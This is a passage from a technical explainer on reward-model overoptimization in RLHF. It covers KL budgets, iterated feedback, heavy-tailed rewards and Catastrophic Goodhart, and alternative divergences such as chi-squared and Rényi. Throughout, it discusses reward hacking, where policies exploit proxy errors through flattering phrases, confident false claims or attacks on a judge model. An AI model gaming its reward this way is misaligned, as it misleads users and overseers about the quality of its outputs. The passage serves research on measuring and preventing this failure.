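Ackermann and colleagues think that resets guide training toward flat regions, where small changes to the network's parameters barely affect the reward. In their runs, the proxy agreed better with the gold judge in these regions. Whatever the reason, gold reward in this experiment depended on the training path as well as on KL.

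With resets, the win rate against reference summaries rose for three models, including the 1-billion-parameter model, where it went from 62.2% to 78.1%. It fell slightly for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 82.5% to 82.0%.

### Collecting feedback in several rounds

Another way to improve the gold frontier is to collect new preferences during training and retrain the proxy on them. Gao and colleagues used their PPO curve to predict the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new proxy. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

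k × (d/k) × [α − β log(d/k)] = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Training in k rounds yields βd log k more gain than a single round over the same distance. In the invented PPO example, one round that reaches 55 nats yields a gain of 1.03, while two rounds over the same total distance yield 1.75.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of PPO with a 410-million-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold judge and a very weak KL penalty, using eight random seeds for most methods. In the first round, gold reward collapsed once KL exceeded about 200 nats. Later rounds avoided the collapse and reached higher gold rewards at the same KL, although the improvement slowed after the third round.

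The best approach trained each new proxy on all the preferences collected so far and restarted the policy from the original supervised model each time. The formula assumes that each round continues from the last, so this approach does not test it. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy instead, the results were much worse. The policy overoptimized in the early rounds and did not recover, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

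The formula is compatible with this failure. It implies the total gain is k times the gain from one round, so extra rounds help only if each one stops while its gain is still positive. Wolf and colleagues ran every round for 6,000 steps, long enough for the first round to go well past its peak.

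## Whether equal KL means equal optimization pressure

Two policies with the same KL can have faced very different amounts of optimization pressure. Much of one policy's KL may come from changes that don't affect reward, while another policy may have made a few rare responses thousands of times as likely while adding very little KL. Equal KL is still useful for roughly comparing drift, and it usually means the same ceiling on reward applies to both policies.

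### Three meanings of KL

Researchers use KL to measure drift and optimization pressure, and to set a budget. As a measure of drift, KL counts every change in a policy's probabilities, regardless of its effect on reward.

A KL budget limits how much reward a policy can gain. If rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, a gain of 2σ requires a KL of at least 2 nats. However, a policy can also have a KL of 2 nats without gaining any reward.

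KL measures optimization pressure only if it indicates how hard a method has selected for proxy reward. Aouad and colleagues treat it this way when they call a KL budget "optimization effort". This suits the two methods they tested, best-of-n and tilting, because both reweight responses by proxy reward alone, but training can change a policy in many other ways.

Gao and colleagues reject the idea that equal KL means equal optimization pressure when comparing different algorithms. They found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar effect. They also argue that some changes raise KL without affecting proxy or gold reward, and that a very small, well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially. They do not work out how large either effect can be, but simple examples show that both can be large.

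### KL spent on changes unrelated to reward

For a single prompt, KL is the sum of two parts:

KL(π || ρ) = KL between the two policies' reward distributions + average KL between their distributions over responses with equal reward.

Only a change in the reward distribution can raise average reward. Part of the KL comes from this change, and the rest comes from favoring some responses over others that earn the same reward. The second part accounted for 0.62 of the 0.99 nats in the earlier example with two equally good wordings.

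Suppose proxy rewards under the reference policy are normal with standard deviation σ, and two tuned policies each have a KL of 2 nats. The first is a tilted policy, which raises mean reward by 2σ, the most possible at that KL. The second always begins its responses with "Certainly", whereas the reference policy does so in 37% of its responses, independently of their reward. This change accounts for log(1/0.37), or about 1 nat, of the KL and does not raise reward. The remaining nat can raise mean reward by at most 1.41σ.

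The policy with the habit has therefore selected for proxy reward only as hard as a tilted policy at 1 nat. Best-of-8 gains about the same amount, 1.42σ, at 1.20 nats. If a fraction w of a policy's KL comes from changes unrelated to the proxy reward, the policy can reach at most √(1 − w) of the ceiling. When w is 90%, this limit is 32%, close to what PPO's roughly tenfold use of KL would imply. But unrelated changes may not explain all of PPO's shortfall, because a policy can also shift its reward distribution inefficiently.

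Such changes add up over long responses. An irrelevant drift of 0.005 nats per token comes to 1 nat over 200 tokens. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) raises the same problem for limits on how far an AI agent may change in one update. It proposes a distance that can ignore changes with no effect on reward. A limit of δ on this distance allows every update that a KL limit of 2δ² allows, plus some harmless updates that the KL limit would reject.

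This KL doesn't increase reward, but the habit is still real drift, and a user may dislike it even if it doesn't change the reward model's score.

### KL concentrated on rare responses

Best-of-n can return a response only if it appears among the n draws. The chance of that is at most n times the response's reference probability, so best-of-n never makes a response, or a group of responses, more than n times as likely. This holds for any reward model, with or without ties.

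KL alone provides no such guarantee. Suppose a group of responses has a total reference probability of one in a million. Tuning raises it to 1% and leaves the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged. The KL is

0.01 × log(10,000) + 0.99 × log(0.99) ≈ 0.08 nats.

Best-of-2 has a KL of 0.19 nats, more than twice that of the tuned policy, but it can at most double the probability of these responses. Over a million queries, the reference policy would give one of them about once, best-of-2 at most about twice, and the tuned policy about 10,000 times.

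Best-of-n needs far more KL to produce the same change. Even if the reward model ranks these responses highest, n has to be about 10,000 for best-of-n to return one of them 1% of the time. Its KL is then 8.2 nats, 100 times that of a policy that reaches the same 1% by targeting them directly. With a KL of 2 nats, a policy that targets them could return them 18% of the time.

Averaging KL over prompts can also hide a large change on a few of them. If a policy always gives a response with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy on 1% of prompts, and matches the reference policy on the rest, its KL is 13.8 nats on the affected prompts but only 0.14 nats on average.

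How much a method gains by concentrating KL in this way depends on the reward distribution. If rewards are normally distributed, moving 1% of probability onto the top one-in-a-million responses raises average reward by only 0.05σ, while spreading the same KL over many fairly good responses can raise it by up to 0.41σ. Concentrating KL can work better when a few responses have extreme rewards.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

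A reward distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential function as t grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL budget does not limit proxy reward if proxy rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. For any target reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy within the budget has a mean proxy reward above the target.

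The proof constructs such a policy by raising the probability of a reward above t to c/t. These rewards are all larger than t, so they add at least c to the average when t is large. The KL is at most about

(c/t) × log[1/(reference probability of a reward above t)].

When the tail is heavy, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL approaches zero as t increases. The policy keeps the relative probabilities of responses with equal rewards, so none of its KL comes from changes unrelated to reward.

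For example, suppose rewards are at least 1 and exceed t with probability 1/t³, which gives an average of 1.5.

| Threshold t | Reference probability of exceeding t | Tuned probability | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 15 | 0.0003 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 0.000005 |

Best-of-2 has a KL of 0.19 nats here but raises average reward by only 0.3. On a plot of proxy reward against KL, reward would have no finite upper bound at any positive KL.

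If the extreme rewards are errors, gold reward need not improve at all. Kwa and colleagues show that when gold rewards are light-tailed but errors make proxy rewards heavy-tailed, proxy reward can grow without limit while gold reward ends up no higher than the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. Their theorem proves that such policies exist, but they note that whether training finds one depends on the training dynamics.

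#### When KL does limit the gain

When rewards are light-tailed, any limit on KL also limits average reward, and the largest possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL limit does. With an exponential tail, where the probability of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ, the same construction needs a KL of nearly c nats to raise average reward by c, however high the threshold.

Kwa and colleagues also give conditions under which optimizing the proxy keeps improving gold reward. Suppose proxy reward has a continuous distribution and is the sum of gold reward and an independent error, both light-tailed, and gold reward has no upper limit. Then weakening the KL penalty raises the tilted policy's gold reward without limit.

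The independence assumption matters. In one of their examples, gold rewards follow a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with variance 4 when gold reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of gold reward, so the proxy looks unbiased. But the highest proxy rewards come almost entirely from responses in the noisy range, so selecting for ever higher proxy reward brings average gold reward to about 1 and no further. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but selection favors the top of the noisy range.)

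#### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model, the larger model's rewards were approximately normally distributed. On random tokens, the smaller model's rewards also looked normally distributed, but it was unclear whether the larger model's were.

They then searched for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. The best one had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts, but its probability under the chat model was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. Returning it 1% of the time would cost 13.35 nats and raise average reward by only 0.019. (The paper prints 0.026, which does not match the rewards it gives.)

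The difference between 13.35 nats and the 0.08 nats of the earlier example comes from how rare the responses are under the reference policy. Shifting probability to strings that the reference policy would essentially never write increases KL a lot. Shifting it to fluent exploits, such as a flattering phrase or a confident false claim, increases KL much less because the reference policy already produces them occasionally.

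The results cover only two reward models and one search method, so they can't rule out heavy tails elsewhere, but they suggest that light-tailed rewards are a reasonable starting assumption for similar models. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the overoptimization Gao and colleagues saw came from errors that depend on gold reward, not from heavy tails.

### Where equal KL is still informative

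Tang and colleagues used KL as a common budget when they compared online and offline training. They concluded that online training usually has a higher win rate at the same KL, which does not depend on equal KL meaning equal optimization pressure. If drift is what matters, a method that drifts in ways that don't improve its win rate should have a lower curve. But the comparison would not show that the two methods had exploited their training signal equally hard at that KL.

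Aouad and colleagues' limit on what can be learned from preference data also implies a KL budget, which they suggest should be on the order of log(pM), where pM reflects the number of comparisons relevant to a given prompt. A smaller budget misses possible gains, and a larger one risks overoptimization. The rule suits policies that use KL efficiently, but a PPO run that wastes most of its KL might need to go well past this budget to learn what it can from the data.

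#### KL as a measure of preserved abilities

Beirami and colleagues treat a low KL as a sign that a model has kept its abilities. The strongest evidence for this comes from an image-classification network studied by Shenfeld and colleagues. In that network, KL in the direction used on frontier plots predicted forgetting almost as well as KL in the reverse direction (R² of 0.93 versus 0.96). Total variation, which measures the overall amount of probability moved, had an R² of 0.80, and measures of how much the network's weights changed had R² values between 0.34 and 0.58. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a network by supervised learning on the correct labels closest in KL to the original model's predictions. It forgot less than the network trained by reinforcement learning, which supports their view that drift matters more than the training algorithm.

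The relationship is weaker for language models. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and lost performance across models, methods and datasets, and a larger KL did not always mean more forgetting. They measured KL with the original model as the first argument.

The choice of prompts may explain some of this inconsistency. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that limiting KL on a new task prevents forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old data. It proves that KL measured on the old policy's text for an earlier task does limit the loss on that task. Someone who wants to preserve a model's coding ability should therefore measure KL on both coding prompts and the tuning prompts.

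#### KL within one method

KL tracks optimization much more reliably within a single method than across methods, as the smooth curves that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO and best-of-n illustrate. A researcher can reasonably use KL to decide when to stop a PPO run if earlier runs had the same setup.

High KL can indicate overoptimization with one reward model but not with another. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model so that it no longer overestimates unfamiliar responses. With the original reward model, a policy trained with a KL penalty did much better than one trained without it. With the pessimistic model, the policy trained without the penalty did better.

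In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, the reward model's accuracy was correlated with the size of the training gradient, which gives another signal of when a reward model can be trusted. Penalizing large gradients gave a higher win rate than a KL penalty in preference tuning. In mathematics tasks, it kept policies from focusing too much on answer format or exploiting a language-model judge. Gradient size can help control training, but it can't serve as a common horizontal axis because best-of-n has no training gradient.

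### Other horizontal axes

The table compares five policies, again with normally distributed proxy rewards. The χ² column gives the chi-squared divergence, which averages probability ratios instead of their logarithms. The last column gives the largest factor by which a policy raises the probability of any response.

| Policy | Proxy reward gain | KL (nats) | χ² | Largest probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
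| Tilted policy | 2.00σ | 2.0 | 54 | No limit |
| Best-of-19 | 1.84σ | 2.0 | 8.8 | 19 |
| Tilted policy with the "Certainly" habit | 1.41σ | 2.0 | 19 | No limit |
| Best-of-2 | 0.56σ | 0.19 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 1% of probability on the top one-in-a-million responses | 0.05σ | 0.08 | 100 | 10,000 |

The first three policies have equal KL but differ in proxy reward and χ². The policy in the last row has the lowest KL and the highest χ².

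#### Proxy reward

Using proxy reward as the horizontal axis, as Gao and colleagues also did, solves the problem of unrelated changes, because they add nothing to proxy reward. A researcher can also report the n at which best-of-n reaches the same proxy reward as a trained policy. By this measure, the policy with the "Certainly" habit would be equivalent to best-of-8.

However, proxy reward ignores drift. It also can't measure the pressure applied by offline DPO, which never trains against the plotted scores. An average can also hide whether gains are concentrated in a few responses, since a gain of 1 on every response and a gain of 100 on 1% of responses give the same average. Plotting several percentiles of proxy reward would distinguish the two cases.

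Comparing proxy and gold rewards shows more directly than KL does whether overoptimization has begun. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies legal reasoning models, tracks the correlation between the two rewards over a moving window of training. It also computes a regret gap, the gain in proxy reward minus a rescaled gain in gold reward. The scale comes from the first 10% of training, when the two rewards are assumed to still rise together.

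Both diagnostics measure the damage from optimization rather than the pressure that caused it, and both need gold rewards throughout training. The regret gap will be wrong if the proxy was already misleading at the start. The correlation can also fall simply because a policy's responses have become more uniform in quality.

#### Chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence is

χ² = the average of π(y|x)/ρ(y|x) over responses y drawn from π, minus 1.

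KL is never larger than χ², but χ² can be far larger than KL. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that χ² is the better measure of how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. The reason is a general inequality:

average error under π ≤ √[(1 + χ²) × mean squared error under ρ].

Suppose a reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is 0.1. Its average error is at most 0.12 under best-of-2, but can reach 1.0 under the policy in the table's last row, even though that policy has a lower KL. The average error can equal the limit given by the inequality. In the earlier example from Dandapanthula and colleagues, where a tilted policy gave a bad response 96% of the time, both are 1.91.

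χ² also remains a valid budget for many heavy-tailed rewards. If rewards have standard deviation σ under the reference policy, no policy can gain more than σ × √χ². In the heavy-tailed example, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 1 million lowers KL from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats but raises χ² from about 100,000 to 100 million.

Penalizing χ² instead of KL makes policies more cautious. Suppose rewards range from 0 to R. The best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to exp(R/β) times as likely as under the reference policy. If the penalty is β times half of χ², the definition Huang and colleagues use, the limit is 1 + R/β. When R/β is 10, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

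Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved a guarantee for gold reward. If r is the correlation between proxy and gold rewards under the reference policy, and each gain is in standard deviations of its own reward, then

gold gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

If proxy rewards are normally distributed and r = 0.8, the formula guarantees a gain in gold reward of at least 0.44 standard deviations for best-of-4 and 0.09 for best-of-19, but does not guarantee any gain for best-of-64. These are worst-case bounds, so actual gains may be much larger.

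Laidlaw and colleagues also trained language models with the χ² and KL penalties, using a larger reward model as the gold judge and five random seeds. At the best penalty strength for each, median gold reward was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL. The reference policy scored 16.37, and a policy trained without a penalty scored 9.16. The 0.13 difference between the penalties is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs, which was 0.27. The standard deviation across the χ² runs was only 0.07, so the experiment is better evidence that χ² improves stability than that it increases reward.

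As a plotting axis, χ² still counts changes unrelated to reward, and it becomes very hard to estimate at high KL. For a tilted policy at 8 nats with normal rewards, half of the average ratio comes from a group of responses that appears about once in 32,000 policy samples. A few hundred samples would usually include none of these responses, so the estimate would be far too low.

#### Maximum probability ratio

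The largest probability ratio directly limits how much more common any behavior can become. If the reference policy leaks private information once in a million responses, a policy with a maximum ratio of 19 leaks it at most 19 times in a million. Best-of-n has such a limit by construction.

For trained networks, this axis is usually impractical. Sampling can give a lower bound on the maximum, but not an upper bound. The maximum also grows very quickly with response length. If tuning makes each token of one 200-token response 10% more likely, the whole response becomes about 190 million times as likely. An increase this large could reflect a dangerous exploit or a slightly more consistent writing style.

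Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use a family of measures that includes all three divergences. The Rényi divergence of order α is

log(the average of [π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]^(α − 1) over responses drawn from π) / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL as α approaches 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio of policy to reference probability as α grows. Higher orders give more weight to the responses whose probabilities rose most relative to the reference.

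Limiting a Rényi divergence provably keeps the possible gain finite for a class of heavy-tailed rewards where a KL limit can fail. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model through particular tokens, higher-order penalties limited extreme rewards better than KL did, and proxy and gold rewards agreed more closely. These settings were designed to expose the weakness of KL, so they do not show that ordinary reward models need a different penalty. A Rényi divergence of order 2 may be a reasonable compromise for plotting, but it is as hard to estimate at high KL as χ² is.

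#### Compute

Compute is easy to measure and matters to anyone paying for a system, but which method uses less of it depends on how often people use the model. Suppose a PPO run takes as much compute as generating and scoring 10 million responses. Best-of-64 needs 63 more responses per query than the trained policy, so it uses less total compute only up to about 159,000 queries.

Compute is also a poor measure of pressure. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) notes that in best-of-n, n sets both the compute budget and the strength of selection. Increasing n makes the candidates more likely to include a good response, but also increases the risk of picking one that the reward model overrates. The paper proves that, in some problems, the resulting loss of gold reward grows roughly with the reward model's root-mean-square error times √n.

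InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative to best-of-n, separates the two roles. A penalty coefficient sets how strongly it selects, and extra samples only bring it closer to the corresponding χ²-penalized policy. In a test on grade-school math problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism did not decline. Two methods can therefore draw the same number of samples but apply very different amounts of optimization pressure.
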